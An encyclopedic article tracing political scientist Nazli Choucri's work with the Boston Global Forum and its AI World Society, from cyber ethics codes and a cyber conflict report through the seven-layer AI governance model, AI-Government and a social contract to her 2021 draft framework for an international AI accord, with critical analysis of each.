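# Nazli Choucri and the Boston Global Forum's AI World Society

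## Choucri, the Boston Global Forum and the start of the AI World Society, 2012–2017

The AI World Society (AIWS) is an initiative to develop values, norms and standards for the peaceful use of artificial intelligence. It is run by the Boston Global Forum, a think tank in Boston, and its offshoot, the Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation. Nazli Choucri, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has worked with them since the mid-2010s. She helped write the initiative's 2018 model of AI governance and its 2020 social contract, and a draft framework for an international accord on AI appeared under her own name in 2021. Most of the record comes from the Forum and the Institute themselves. They give people titles freely and sometimes inconsistently, so it takes some care to establish who founded or wrote what.

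Choucri's field is conflict between states. She joined MIT in 1969, and a long line of her research builds on lateral pressure theory, which her co-author Robert North introduced and which links a country's characteristics to its behavior abroad. She later turned to cyberspace. New America, a Washington think tank, describes her current subject as politics in three "spaces": traditional geopolitics, the natural environment, and cyberspace, which, unlike the other two, was built by people. *International Relations in the Cyber Age: The Co-Evolution Dilemma*, which she wrote with David D. Clark, is about how cyberspace and relations between states keep changing each other. She also led a joint MIT–Harvard project on cyber international relations and edits an MIT Press series on global environmental accords, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *PROF. NAZLI CHOUCRI*. She came to the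 Forum through cybersecurity, and her background when she came to AI was in the study of conflict and international agreements.

### The Forum and the people who run it

Michael Dukakis and Nguyen Anh Tuan founded the Forum in December 2012 and the Michael Dukakis Institute three years later, according to conference biographies from the Institute. Dukakis had been governor of Massachusetts three times and the Democratic candidate for US president in 1988, and Tuan had founded the Vietnamese online newspaper VietNamNet. NYU DRI's *Boston Global Forum* (2025), a short profile from an institute at New York University, also lists two Harvard professors as co-founders of the Forum: Thomas Patterson, who studies politics and the press, and John Quelch, a marketing specialist. The Forum's early subjects included labour practices in poor countries, North Korea's nuclear weapons and the South China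 Sea, and it turned to technology later.

As of December 2026, Dukakis is still the Forum's chairman. Boston Global Forum's *Michael S. Dukakis* (2013), a biography the Forum has since updated to 2026, lists him as chairman of both its Board of Directors and its Board of Thinkers. He is now chairman emeritus of the Institute. Nguyen is the Forum's co-chair and chief executive, according to a March announcement (Boston Global Forum, 2026), and Michael Dukakis Institute's *NGUYEN ANH TUAN* lists him as the Institute's director.

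Patterson was last listed as a member of the Forum's Board of Directors and as the Institute's research director, but he may no longer hold either post. The listing is in Boston Global Forum's *Nguyen Anh Tuan*, a page of board biographies. His entry looks years old because it still describes him as acting director of a Harvard research centre, a post he took up in July 2015. The same page still lists Dukakis as the Institute's chairman.

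### The cyber code

*The Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC)* (Dukakis, Nguyen et al., 2015), the Forum's first attempt at writing rules for technology, appeared on 23 September 2015. It set out duties for five kinds of actor: ordinary internet users ("net citizens"), policy makers, IT engineers, business firms and their leaders, and educators and other influential people or institutions. Nguyen conceived the draft. Its five named authors, who did not include Choucri, were Dukakis, Nguyen, Patterson, Quelch and Carlos Alberto Torres, a member of the Forum's Board of Thinkers.

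Version 1.0 is mostly about manners and good character. Users should "be honest" and "show respect". Engineers should not create viruses or launch denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a system with traffic until it fails. Policy makers should not spy online "at any level" or on any target, and should take no part in "any form of cyber wars". They should also refrain from "unfairly" criticising opponents, other countries, institutions and brands. Version 1.0 does not define "unfairly", so a government could use this rule to justify a good deal of censorship.

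The authors invited comments and planned a second version for December 2015. It probably came later than that, since the Forum was still reprinting version 1.0 as its code at the end of May 2016. The second version has no date, but it does have four new authors: Choucri, Allan Cytryn, Derek Reveron and John Savage. With them the content changed a great deal. Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC) version 2.0*, kept the five kinds of actor and replaced nearly everything under them:

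- Users get practical security advice, such as updating software, using strong passwords and keeping them private.
- Engineers should protect privacy in their designs and use the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the US standards agency.
- Firms should share information about threats with companies in similar businesses, subject to reasonable safeguards.
- Policy makers should adopt norms that governments had already negotiated. The authors summarised sixteen of them, twelve from a United Nations group of government experts that reported in 2015 and four from the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies.

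The changes to the code are clearest in the section for policy makers. The flat ban on cyber spying was replaced by a G7 norm against stealing trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial gain, which does not cover espionage for reasons of state. The ban on cyber war was replaced by a statement that a state may invoke its right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter if a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack. Under the new text, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly harm the teams that respond to computer emergencies. A duty to respect UN resolutions on privacy and freedom of expression replaced the rule about unfair criticism.

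This code is less idealistic and more usable than the first version, because governments had already accepted much of what it asked of them. The timing is consistent with the new authors having made the change, particularly Choucri, a scholar of international relations, but nobody recorded who wrote which clause. The larger group did not fix the first version's main weakness, which is that it provides for no one to check whether actors keep the rules and sets no consequences for breaking them. The nearest thing to an incentive in both versions is a call to create honours and awards for people who make cyberspace safer.

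The Forum acted on that last point by giving its own award to Shinzo Abe, then prime minister of Japan, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel in 2015, and to the UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon in 2016. The social contract for AI that Choucri co-signed in 2020 kept the cyber work's practice of sorting duties by type of actor, with separate duties for individuals, governments, businesses and others.

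### The Ise-Shima norms and the report on cyber conflict

Japan hosted the G7 summit at Ise-Shima in May 2016, and the Forum prepared a document for it. Boston Global Forum's *Conference* (2016), an announcement dated 30 May, reports that the Forum had published the "G7 Ise-Shima Cyber-Security Norms". These norms were the think tank's own text, which it elsewhere calls the BGF–G7 Summit Initiative. The G7 governments issued a separate statement on cyberspace. It is uncertain whether Choucri contributed to the norms, since the announcement lists no authors and neither the Institute's biography of her nor New America's mentions them.

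The Forum next planned to put the cyber code into practice through focus groups and a conference at Harvard that September with a UNESCO chair in global citizenship education at the University of California, Los Angeles. It wanted schools and universities to spread the code, an approach better suited to advice about passwords than to norms on attacking power grids.

Choucri co-wrote *Preventing Cyber Conflict* (Cytryn, Choucri and colleagues, 2016), the report that the Forum issued for Global Cybersecurity Day, its annual event on 12 December. The report started from a gap in the results of the G7 summit. The leaders had endorsed international law and voluntary norms in cyberspace, but their communiqué did not address cyber conflict itself, although dozens of countries were building military cyber commands.

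The argument is about escalation. Cyber weapons cost very little compared with conventional forces, and states understand them poorly. Software for spying is easily confused with software for sabotage, so a government that finds foreign code in its military systems has to guess what the code is for. If it fears losing those systems, it may strike first. The paper's worst case is foreign code in a nuclear command centre during an unresolved conflict, with India and Pakistan as the example.

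They defined a cyber attack as an action, launched through computers or networks, that either causes physical damage equivalent to a use of force or corrupts critical information badly enough to harm national welfare to a similar degree. The second part is more ambitious because it covers attacks that do no physical damage. In their view, disabling much of a country's electricity grid at a time of high tension could count as a use of force, and so could the loss of GPS. Altering the result of a national election "may" count, because it resembles replacing the executive by force. They gave no threshold and accepted that someone would have to judge each case.

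Their remedies build on the existing UN, G7 and G20 norms and add nine measures. Some are routine, such as ranking national assets by value and holding regular security drills. Two go further, calling on states to set up risk reduction centres with hotlines to their counterparts abroad and to ban implanting software in one another's high-value systems in peacetime.

The ban neatly avoids the need to judge intent. If nobody can tell a spying tool from a weapon, it is simpler to forbid both where a mistake would be most dangerous. But the ban would also forbid a kind of espionage that version 2.0 of the cyber code had stopped forbidding, and it depends on finding hidden code and proving whose it is. The authors knew that attribution was a weak point, since improving it is another of the nine measures. They did not explain why states that benefit from such implants would give them up.

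As evidence that restraint can work, they cited a 2015 agreement between the United States and China, after which, they wrote, the theft of commercial secrets "has greatly subsided". They supported this with one news report, published about a year after the agreement. They also pointed to how rarely states had openly used destructive cyber weapons. The exceptions they gave were Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and Shamoon, which wiped computers at the Saudi state oil company. Their most far-reaching proposal was an international centre to monitor and combat cyber threats, for which states "may have to surrender some sovereignty".

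### The launch of AIWS

On 22 November 2017 the Michael Dukakis Institute launched the AI World Society. According to its announcement, the initiative was meant to limit the harm that AI does to people and to use AI's benefits to "reform and renovate" political systems everywhere, making them more honest, compassionate and just. A second announcement, *Gov. Michael Dukakis and Tuan Nguyen Launch Artificial Intelligence World Society (AIWS)*, gives a longer list of plans. They include restraining AI through an ethical framework and a set of standards, norms and regulations, and using it in public services, education, "political solutions" and judging international conflicts. Dukakis hoped that AI might one day help to govern without the influence of wealthy donors.

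The two purposes are harder to reconcile than the announcements suggest. Rules that restrain AI need human institutions strong enough to enforce them, but the same initiative also aimed to use AI to help reform those institutions and to judge disputes between states. It could pursue both, but someone would have to decide which uses of AI in government the rules permit. In 2017 there was no text on that, only a plan for monthly roundtables with scholars from Harvard, MIT, Brown and Northeastern and people from companies such as Google and Intel.

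AIWS soon gained a more prominent partner, the World Leadership Alliance–Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers. The Club's own initiative, Next Generation Democracy, aims to help democracies meet their citizens' needs and preserve their freedom. By April 2018 the Club was collaborating with the Forum and the Institute on AIWS, and its president, the former Latvian president Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, was co-chairing AIWS activities with Dukakis. *The AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy* (Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues, 2018), the source for these details, was AIWS's first large document, written to bring the development of AI into line with the Club's programme. It describes AIWS as a set of values, ideas and protocols, which is more modest than the "world society" of the launch.

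In practice, AIWS came out of the Forum's cybersecurity group, which had taken up AI. Six of the eight listed authors, including Choucri, had also been named on the December 2016 report on cyber conflict.

### Choucri's titles

Both launch announcements name two founders of AIWS, Dukakis and Nguyen. Choucri is in neither list. Over the years, though, she has collected a number of titles that put her close to the beginning:

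- *Member of the Forum's Board of Thinkers and "Cyber-politics Director" of the Institute.* Both are in the Institute's biography of her. It has no date, but it credits her with eleven books where New America's has twelve, so it is probably the older of the two.
- *Forum board member.* Nguyen (2021), in *Remaking the World*, the Forum's book of essays and documents, uses this title for her, and so does Boston Global Forum's *Nazli Choucri, MIT GSSD, and AIWS Natural AI* (2024). It seems to mean the Board of Directors, because the Boston Global Forum page for that board has an entry that fits her.
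- *"Founding member" of AIWS.* This is New America's phrase, in an undated biography.
- *Co-founder of AIWS.net.* The Boston Global Forum names her among seven people who established this "innovation network" on 12 December 2019, two years after AIWS itself. The others were Dukakis, Nguyen, Patterson, Alex Pentland of MIT, David Silbersweig of Harvard and Christo Wilson of Northeastern.
- *Committee seats.* She has been on AIWS's History of AI Board and, according to Michael Dukakis Institute's *Nazli Choucri*, on its Standards and Practice Committee.

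AIWS and AIWS.net are easy to confuse, which could lead a reader to mistake Choucri for a co-founder of the whole initiative. Boston Global Forum's *Artificial Intelligence World Society* distinguishes the two. AIWS is to identify and publish principles, and AIWS.net is to build applications that follow them and report on those who don't. The 2021 book is the best check on Choucri's role because it lists everyone's titles together. It lists Dukakis and Nguyen each as "Co-Founder of the AI World Society" and Choucri as an MIT professor and Forum board member. She can still fairly be called a "founding member" if that means someone who took part from early on.

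Even the founders' titles have changed. GARP (2025), a professional association for risk managers, reported that Dukakis had credited the AIWS project to Nguyen's leadership. In its March 2026 announcement, the Forum called Nguyen "Founder of the AI World Society", and by that November the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS* listed him as its "Founder and Chief Architect". Dukakis's biography on the Forum's site still lists him as co-founder.

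## The seven-layer model and the plans for AI in government, 2018–2019

The seven-layer model was AIWS's first attempt to spell out rules for AI. Dukakis presented it at Harvard on 25 April 2018 to Canada's consul general, because Canada was hosting that year's G7 summit. The report, only a few pages long, sorts AI governance into seven "layers", from a charter of principles to business applications.

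The idea of layers probably comes from computer networking, where engineers divide the work of sending data into seven layers with an "application layer" at the top. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy*, a notice published before the launch, also called the model's top layer the "application layer". Each layer in a network relies on the one below it, but in the AIWS model only the layers on national law and international agreements clearly build on earlier ones, and the rest are closer to a list of topics.

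Dukakis and colleagues started from the premise that humans are ultimately accountable for AI and must stay so. The report therefore stresses transparency, because people can only audit a system if they can see how it reasons and what it is used for.

### What the layers require

Layer 1, the charter, describes an "AI society" made up of every object that has the characteristics of artificial intelligence. Each such object is an "AI citizen", which on this definition could be a spam filter or a self-driving car. Four rules apply to all of them:

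- An AI citizen cannot threaten or put at risk the health, safety, dignity or freedom of any human.
- It cannot break the law or the social norms of the society in which it operates.
- Its design and performance must be transparent enough to expose its behaviour, and to ensure that it will not endanger humans or other AI citizens or break those laws and norms.
- Its performance must meet basic standards of auditability, with regular audits to help make sure it complies with the other rules.

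The first rule is too strict if read literally. A self-driving car always puts somebody at some risk, yet the report lists fully autonomous vehicles among the expected consumer uses of AI. The rule needs a level of acceptable risk, and the report does not give one. The audit rule is more practical, but it does not specify who does the auditing or how often. *AI World Society and AI-Government* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018), which restated the model for a symposium in St Petersburg that October, weakened the audit rule slightly by dropping the word "regular".

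The other six layers are addressed to different people:

- *Layer 2, ethics.* AI systems, and by implication the people who build and deploy them, must follow the ethics codes of the United Nations and UNESCO. Systems must be honest and "people-centric", respect dignity, privacy and the natural environment, and promote tolerance. They may serve only individuals, groups and governments "that are themselves ethical".
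- *Layer 3, standards.* An AIWS committee is to write standards for data, development and accountability. Governments, companies and universities are "ultimately responsible" for achieving ethical AI.
- *Layer 4, laws.* AIWS will advise political leaders on turning the first three layers into legislation, and on doing so before the technology outruns it.
- *Layer 5, international norms.* States should adopt AIWS's ethics, standards and legal proposals through treaties and other agreements. The G7 leaders should go first, with an agreement that bans autonomous AI weapons.
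- *Layer 6, public services and policymaking.* Political leaders should use AI for data, evaluations and suggestions, but AI cannot do the leading itself.
- *Layer 7, business.* Companies should help develop best practices that keep AI "benevolent" and free from the risk of misuse, error or loss of control.

Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Standards and Practice Committee* lists 24 members of the Layer 3 committee, including Choucri, the physicist Max Tegmark, Ian Goodfellow of Google and Jason Furman, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. The committee's tasks included auditing "behaviors and decisions in the creation of AI", so members from companies might have had to audit their own employers. Another member, Masahiro Fukuhara, had founded GROW360, a Japanese project that the G7 report praises under Layer 6 as an example of AI in policymaking. The other example under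 Layer 6 is SAM, a New Zealand program billed as the world's first AI politician.

### A worked example

Suppose a ministry wants an AI system to decide disability benefit claims. This example is invented because the report has no worked cases.

Layer 1 is the most useful to the ministry. Under the second rule, the ministry has to ask its lawyers whether the law lets a machine refuse a claim. That December, Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues noted in *AIWS Report about AI Ethics* (2018) that people in the European Union can object to automated decisions and require a human to intervene. An auditor can test the system against the third and fourth rules by taking a hundred refused claims and checking whether anyone can reconstruct the reasons; the system fails if nobody can.

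The first rule helps much less. A wrong refusal can damage a sick person's health, and any system will get some claims wrong, as human officials do. The ministry needs to know how many errors are too many and how fast it must correct them.

Under Layer 2, the ministry can check how it handles claimants' private data. It also has to be an ethical government body, and it would almost certainly conclude that it is one. Layer 3 makes both the ministry and its supplier responsible, which matters when a claimant wants to know whom to blame, but it doesn't divide the blame between them. The committee had not yet written the standards they were supposed to follow. Layer 4 includes a promise of advice on legislation but no proposed laws, such as one creating a right of appeal. Layer 5 is almost irrelevant to a domestic benefit claim.

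Layer 6 is about AI advising political leaders, not claims officers, so it leaves open a question it should settle: whether the system may refuse a claim by itself or only recommend a refusal. Layer 7 requires a product free from the risk of error, which no supplier could honestly promise. Beyond statements of good intent, the model gives the ministry only tests of legality, transparency and auditability, all from Layer 1.

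### Obeying the law and protecting dignity

The test of legality is only as good as the law. Suppose the country's statute excludes an ethnic minority from disability benefits. If the system pays their claims, it breaks the second rule, and if it rejects them, it violates their dignity and breaks the first. Because both rules are prohibitions, a system could often satisfy both by doing nothing, but here doing nothing leaves the claimants unpaid. Adding "social norms" to the law makes this harder to resolve, because norms can be harsher than laws and people disagree about what the norms are.

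Layer 2 hints at an answer by requiring AI citizens to respect human dignity, virtue and ethics "first and foremost". Putting dignity above local law is the best way to rescue the model, and may well be the intended reading. But someone must then judge whether a law violates dignity. Leaving that judgement to the system would mean a machine overruling a legislature. If an official makes it instead, the rule should have been written for the official.

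The word "citizen" causes a related problem. Human citizens answer for their own conduct, and a court can fine or imprison them. None of that works on software. The report's premise is that humans are accountable, yet its four basic rules are worded as rules for the AI, which makes it easier for a ministry to say that the system broke them. However, the report gives AI citizens no rights, apart from some protection against being endangered by one another, and says people should "manage and supervise" them. "Citizen" is probably a metaphor for something subject to rules. It would have been safer to write that nobody may deploy a system that fails to meet the four rules.

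The authors anticipated some criticism and wrote that the world is chaotic, with conflicting goals and ideas about norms, and that the model is therefore "aspirational and even idealistic". This is a fair reply to the complaint that the G7 would never adopt it. It is a weaker reply to the problems above, since an ideal can be hard to achieve and still be consistent. They also called the model a "baseline" for guiding AI development, and a baseline has to be definite enough to measure things against.

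### AI-Government

Two months later, four of the same authors, Dukakis, Nguyen, Choucri and Patterson, made a far more concrete proposal. *The concept of AI-government* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) distinguished AI-Government from e-government, which uses information technology to make public agencies work better. AI-Government would use AI to assist decisions in all critical public functions, including the evaluation of public officials.

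The plan centres on a National Decision Making and Data Center. The full text, published in the Michael Dukakis Institute newsletter *Investment in AI in India can help move the whole field ahead*, places it in the office of the president or prime minister. It would link to every ministry and collect data from provinces, cities, villages and schools. The government would use the data to provide services and to evaluate programmes and officials. Under the plan, the centre "guides and informs" human decisions but does not replace them.

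That limit is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The centre is also supposed to be the basis for "automated public service functions", and the list of services includes an AI system for the "targeting, allocation, and monitoring" of public housing, which would involve deciding who gets a flat. An official might approve each allocation, but the paper does not require this or explain what the official would need to know to disagree with the system. If officials approve whatever the centre recommends, the centre is in practice making the decisions. Officials whose performance the centre evaluates have a further reason to approve its recommendations.

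Evaluating officials carries the greater political risk. The centre was meant to provide an "objective basis" for this, but somebody has to choose what to measure, and the centre would belong to the head of government. A prime minister could use it to reward allies and build cases against rivals. The paper mentions feedback from civil society and a taskforce for implementation and evaluation, but it proposes no independent supervisor, no right for officials to see or contest their evaluations, and no special protection for judges or the opposition.

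The paper seems to have been written with a one-party state such as Vietnam in mind, though this is a guess, because it names no country. Under its plan, the government would regulate how data is collected from the "Party Office" and the "National Assembly", and build AI hospitals and schools for remote and mountainous areas. These details fit Vietnam, home of the online newspaper that Nguyen founded, better than they fit any member of the G7. The guess matters because a data centre in the leader's office is more dangerous where voters can't remove the leader, and the model was supposed to serve "Next Generation Democracy".

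The paper describes AI-Government as part of the seven-layer model and says that two of the layers concern it, without identifying them. Layer 6 is surely one of them. The Forum returned to the subject in 2024 with a paper on "AIWS Government".

### An ethics index for governments

The December 2018 ethics report turned from what governments could do with AI to how outsiders might judge them. Dukakis and colleagues proposed a Government AIWS Ethics and Practices Index, which would cover the G7 countries as well as Russia, China and India. It has four categories:

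- *Transparency*: whether a government promotes openness about the data, algorithms, goals and intended effects of AI.
- *Regulation*: whether its laws make public agencies use AI responsibly, restrict harmful private uses, and forbid using AI to disadvantage political opponents.
- *Promotion*: whether it invests in AI that furthers shared human values and refrains from funding autonomous weapons, propaganda and social control.
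- *Implementation*: whether it seriously enforces its own rules, respects international law, and works with companies, universities and non-profits on ethical principles.

These headings are sensible, and the second would have been a good check on AI-Government. A country that gave its prime minister a centre for evaluating officials without protecting the opposition should score badly on it.

But the index could not produce a score, because it has no scale, no weights for the categories and no threshold for passing. It could not be used to rank a country with strict AI laws and a programme to build autonomous weapons against a country with neither. The longer list of criteria is also unfinished, and one entry is only a question about what the core ethical values of AI are to be.

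The only methodological rule is that assessors will judge governments "by the standards of the moment" and expect more of them later. In 2018 hardly any government had laws on AI, so nearly all would have failed a demanding fixed standard. But scores from different years could not be compared, because a government might improve its laws and still drop in the index if the assessors had raised their expectations. An appendix summarises national AI strategies, mostly budgets and stated goals, but does not grade them.

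### What the author lists show

Choucri is listed second on the G7 report, but this doesn't indicate how much of it she wrote, because the names after Dukakis are alphabetical: Choucri, Cytryn, Jones, Nguyen, Patterson, Reveron and Silbersweig. The author list is also slightly uncertain, since the Forum's web page on the report names only seven contributors and leaves out Alex Jones.

The later author lists are not much more informative. The AI-Government paper lists the Institute's chairman and director first, then the other two authors alphabetically, which puts Choucri third of four. *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative 2019* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) follows the same pattern with ten authors. The ethics report, by contrast, lists its ten authors in no obvious order, with Choucri fifth.

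Other people usually presented the work. The Boston Global Forum agenda for the April 2018 launch assigns the seven-layer report to David Silbersweig of Harvard and Ramu Damodaran of the United Nations, and lists Choucri among the speakers and discussants. Thomas Creely of the US Naval War College introduced the ethics index on 12 December, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Introduction of the AIWS Ethics and Practices Index*. Patterson presented the 2019 initiative. Choucri put her name to all of these documents and can fairly be held to their contents. If she contributed a large share to any of them, it was most likely the AI-Government paper, because it had only four authors and credits the concept to all four.

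### What became of the plans

The G7 report promised that all seven layers would be complete by 20 February 2020. Applications would follow, including an AIWS university and an AIWS international court.

Work continued on some layers. Boston Global Forum's *AIWS-G7 Summit Conference introduces AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative and Legal Concepts for AI* (2019) reports that Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, presented legal concepts for Layer 4 at the Forum's conference on 25 April 2019. Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher at Tufts, was also on the agenda to speak about concepts for AIWS standards, which belong to Layer 3.

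But the Forum does not seem to have finished the layers on time, or to have ever announced finishing them. Its mission page for AIWS, which dates from 2020 or later, still lists establishing "concepts and principles" for the seven layers as a task. Three years after the deadline, Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Summary and Update* (2023) claimed that the Forum had "built" AIWS as a seven-layer model of a world. The standards it lists are other documents, such as the social contract and the draft accord that followed this work. Its list of projects includes an AIWS University but not the international court.

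The Institute had planned to publish the index at the April 2019 conference, but neither of the Forum's accounts of the day mentions a score for any country. According to Boston Global Forum's *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative submitted to the French Government* (2019), the Forum gave the French consul general a three-part initiative that day for the summit France was about to host. The parts were called AI-Government, AI-Citizen and AI Government Index. "AI-Citizen" also seems to have changed its meaning by then. The 2019 text describes AI making human citizens "more responsible and empowered", and if the term refers to them, the Forum had dropped its earlier, odder usage.

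The Center for AI and Digital Policy, then part of the Institute, eventually published a ranking on 30 November 2020 under a new name, the AI Social Contract Index. The centre assessed 30 countries on matters such as data privacy, face surveillance and public participation. Boston Global Forum's *The AI Social Contract Index, A New Report That Ranks AI Policies* (2020) calls it the first global ranking of its kind, which suggests that the earlier index had never ranked any countries.

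### The ban on autonomous weapons

The boldest demand in the G7 report was for an agreement among G7 leaders to prohibit the development of autonomous AI weapons and require that AI be developed "only for peaceful purposes". The second part goes much further, since it would also rule out military uses of AI in logistics or intelligence. The report also called for AI experts to pledge not to work on AI weapons, and for a UN treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. It did not discuss inspection, although the software that makes a drone autonomous would be much harder to detect than a stock of nerve gas.

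Governments have since made partial progress. On 21 November 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, expected the work to separate weapons that international humanitarian law forbids from those that states may keep and regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "elaborate".

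This is much less than the Forum asked for. It covers only lethal weapons, it may allow many of them, and states have not decided whether it will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). As the talks were ending, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said it regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

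There is no sign that the Forum's proposal influenced the decision, and the UN was already discussing such weapons in 2018. The ethics report of that December noted that Russia was dismissive of those talks. The convention's members decide by consensus, so Russia could veto a ban there. Going through the G7 would have avoided that veto, but a G7 ban would still have needed US agreement and would not have bound Russia or China. By the report's reasoning that is a serious gap, since it warned that even one state using AI irresponsibly could pose a significant threat.

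## From a social contract to a draft international accord, 2020–2022

In 2020 the AIWS group moved from rules for AI systems to duties for the people and institutions around them. The Social Contract for the AI Age takes its name from the eighteenth-century idea that members of a society agree to cooperate for their common benefit. Philosophers mostly used the idea to explain why people should accept a government, but the Forum wanted an actual document that governments, companies and the United Nations would recognise.

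Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues released version 1.0 of *A New Social Contract in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 5 May, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, which they took as a sign that society urgently needed a new structure. AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020), dated 9 September, is a fuller text. Its ten signatories included Choucri, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and two former national leaders, Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga of Latvia and Zlatko Lagumdžija of Bosnia and Herzegovina.

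### Five centres of power

The contract is meant to balance power among five groups, and like the cyber code it gives each of them its own duties:

- *Individuals* have rights to privacy, control over their data, unrestricted internet access, education about AI and a fair trial. They must not hack or spread disinformation or online hate, and they must pay taxes and provide census data.
- *Governments* have the leading role. They must use AI in ways that are easy to audit, pass laws to make sure it benefits society, provide a safety net and help communities take control of their data.
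- *Businesses* must allow independent audits and adopt common standards, with penalties if they do not comply. Incentives would steer them towards dealing only with companies and countries that uphold the contract.
- *Civil society* monitors governments and firms, takes part in making the rules, and supports data cooperatives, in which people pool their personal data for the benefit of the group.
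- *AI assistants* help people comply with the standards and serve the interests of society. They and the other centres support and supervise one another, and communities of users govern them.

The fifth group does not belong on the list. An assistant that its users govern is their tool, so it can't balance them. In practice the company that trains an assistant mostly controls it, and treating the assistant as a separate centre of power could give that company a second voice. The duties of individuals also have a gap, because the contract guarantees free expression online and prohibits disinformation without assigning anyone to decide what counts as disinformation.

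To carry all this out, the social contract called for a code of ethics, a UN convention on AI and a specialised UN agency. A "Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance" would enforce the contract worldwide. The contract also proposed a system to monitor and evaluate how well governments, companies and individuals uphold common norms and values. Governments would reward people's good work for society with "value" that they could exchange for money or services. Together, these proposals come uncomfortably close to social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens' conduct and gives out benefits accordingly. That can hardly have been the intent, given the contract's privacy rights, but nothing in the text prevents it.

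### From version 1.0 to the book

Version 1.0 had four principles and the September text has six. Three appear in both: AI must respect human rights, its effects on individuals and on society both matter, and the contract should serve sustainable development. The fourth principle in May was that the contract would improve the prospects for "Smart Democracy", a phrase that appears in the September text only in the introduction to the list. The three new principles are that policy should follow trustworthy data, communities should control their own data, and people at every level of society should learn to understand data.

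The other important change was to the alliance. In May Choucri and colleagues wrote that its first members should include the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, India, Australia and Japan, which is the G7 without Italy, plus India and Australia. By September they had dropped the names without explanation. Perhaps they did not want to volunteer governments that had not agreed to join. But the list had at least shown who would enforce the contract. Without it, the contract relied on an alliance with no known members. The plan also had a deeper problem, which the list had made obvious. China would have to join a UN convention and then accept enforcement by a group of democracies.

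The 2021 book *Remaking the World*, which Nguyen edited, reprints the September text with only small changes of wording.

### AIWS City

The September text also added AIWS City, an "all-digital virtual city" that would follow the contract's norms. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *The United Nations 2045 Roundtable* lists the ten members of the city's Board of Leaders. They are the same ten people who signed the contract, including Choucri.

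Much of the contract was untested, so a small-scale trial was reasonable, but the project soon became tied to a property development. According to AI World Society, the Vietnamese company Nova Group signed an agreement with the Institute, which was to help promote NovaWorld Phan Thiet, a $5 billion project on Vietnam's coast, and link the virtual city to the real one. Vietnam Investment Review's *Global forum highlights NovaWorld Phan Thiet as Vietnam’s pilot AI city* described AIWS City as a pilot project that NovaWorld was developing. Because Nova Group had property to promote, it was not the best judge of whether the contract worked. The Michael Dukakis Institute reported that Choucri spoke at an online discussion of the partnership.

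### Choucri's draft accord

The idea of an international agreement on AI goes back to the fifth layer of the 2018 model. In December 2020, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a transatlantic agreement on AI while accepting an award from the Forum. On 25 January 2021, the Forum and the Institute launched their own initiative for a worldwide accord. Boston Global Forum's *Annoucement of the Artificial Intelligence International Accord Initiative* (2021) lists three goals: a consensus on the framework, a democratic alliance to support it, and a monitoring system to record violations by governments and businesses.

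Choucri wrote the framework. Boston Global Forum's *Professor Nazli Choucri will present the Framework for AI International Accord* (2021) announced that she would present version 1.0 on 28 April, and its *Professor Nazli Choucri presents the Draft of Framework for AI International Accord* (2021) confirms that she did so that day. The framework then became the second chapter of *Remaking the World*, right after the social contract, which Nguyen called the accord's theoretical and ethical foundation. The Forum produced the book with United Nations Academic Impact, a UN programme for universities, so the UN's name on the cover does not mean governments had endorsed the contents. Dukakis wrote in his foreword that some of the ideas would "undoubtedly, and properly, fall by the wayside".

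A revised version appears in *Policy Lab Fundamental Rights in AI & Digital Societies* (2021), Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum's report of an online conference that September. MIT's political science department issued the framework as a working paper, *Framework for Global Accord on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Choucri, 2022), which acknowledges support from the department and the US Department of Defense. The paper's abstract is nearly the same as the opening of the book chapter.

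In the chapter, Choucri reused passages from the 2020 contract, including some that were in version 1.0 but not in the September text. One is a count of at least 20 countries that had announced AI strategies. Another is the conclusion that all countries are learning to manage "unknowns", which was said to make the world ready for a social contract in May 2020 and for an accord in 2021. The reuse suggests that Choucri drafted the contract's introduction, but doesn't prove it. Version 1.0 had seven authors, who presumably all had the same draft, and her name comes first only because the list is alphabetical.

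### What, why, who and how

Choucri began with how little anyone knew about AI. She wrote of "known unknowns and unknown unknowns" and of a possible "total loss of human control", at a time when most new uses of AI were unregulated. She argued for acting early because countries had not yet settled into opposing camps on AI, and agreement would be easier before they did.

She organised the accord around four questions, including what it should be, why the world needs it and who must take part. It is to be an agreement on an inclusive and equitable course of action, focused on relations among people, governments and other institutions. Its purpose is to find common ground and manage threats fairly. It requires six kinds of participant: individuals, governments, companies, civil society, AI innovators, and analysts of ethics and responsibility. The list no longer includes AI assistants, which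 the contract had treated as a fifth centre of power.

For *how*, she announced "five basic principles" and then gave four:

- *Fairness and justice for all*, which every public and private body should both practise and expect.
- *Responsibility and accountability* for policies and decisions, in government and in business.
- *The precautionary principle*, the rule that possible serious harm justifies care before there is full proof of it.
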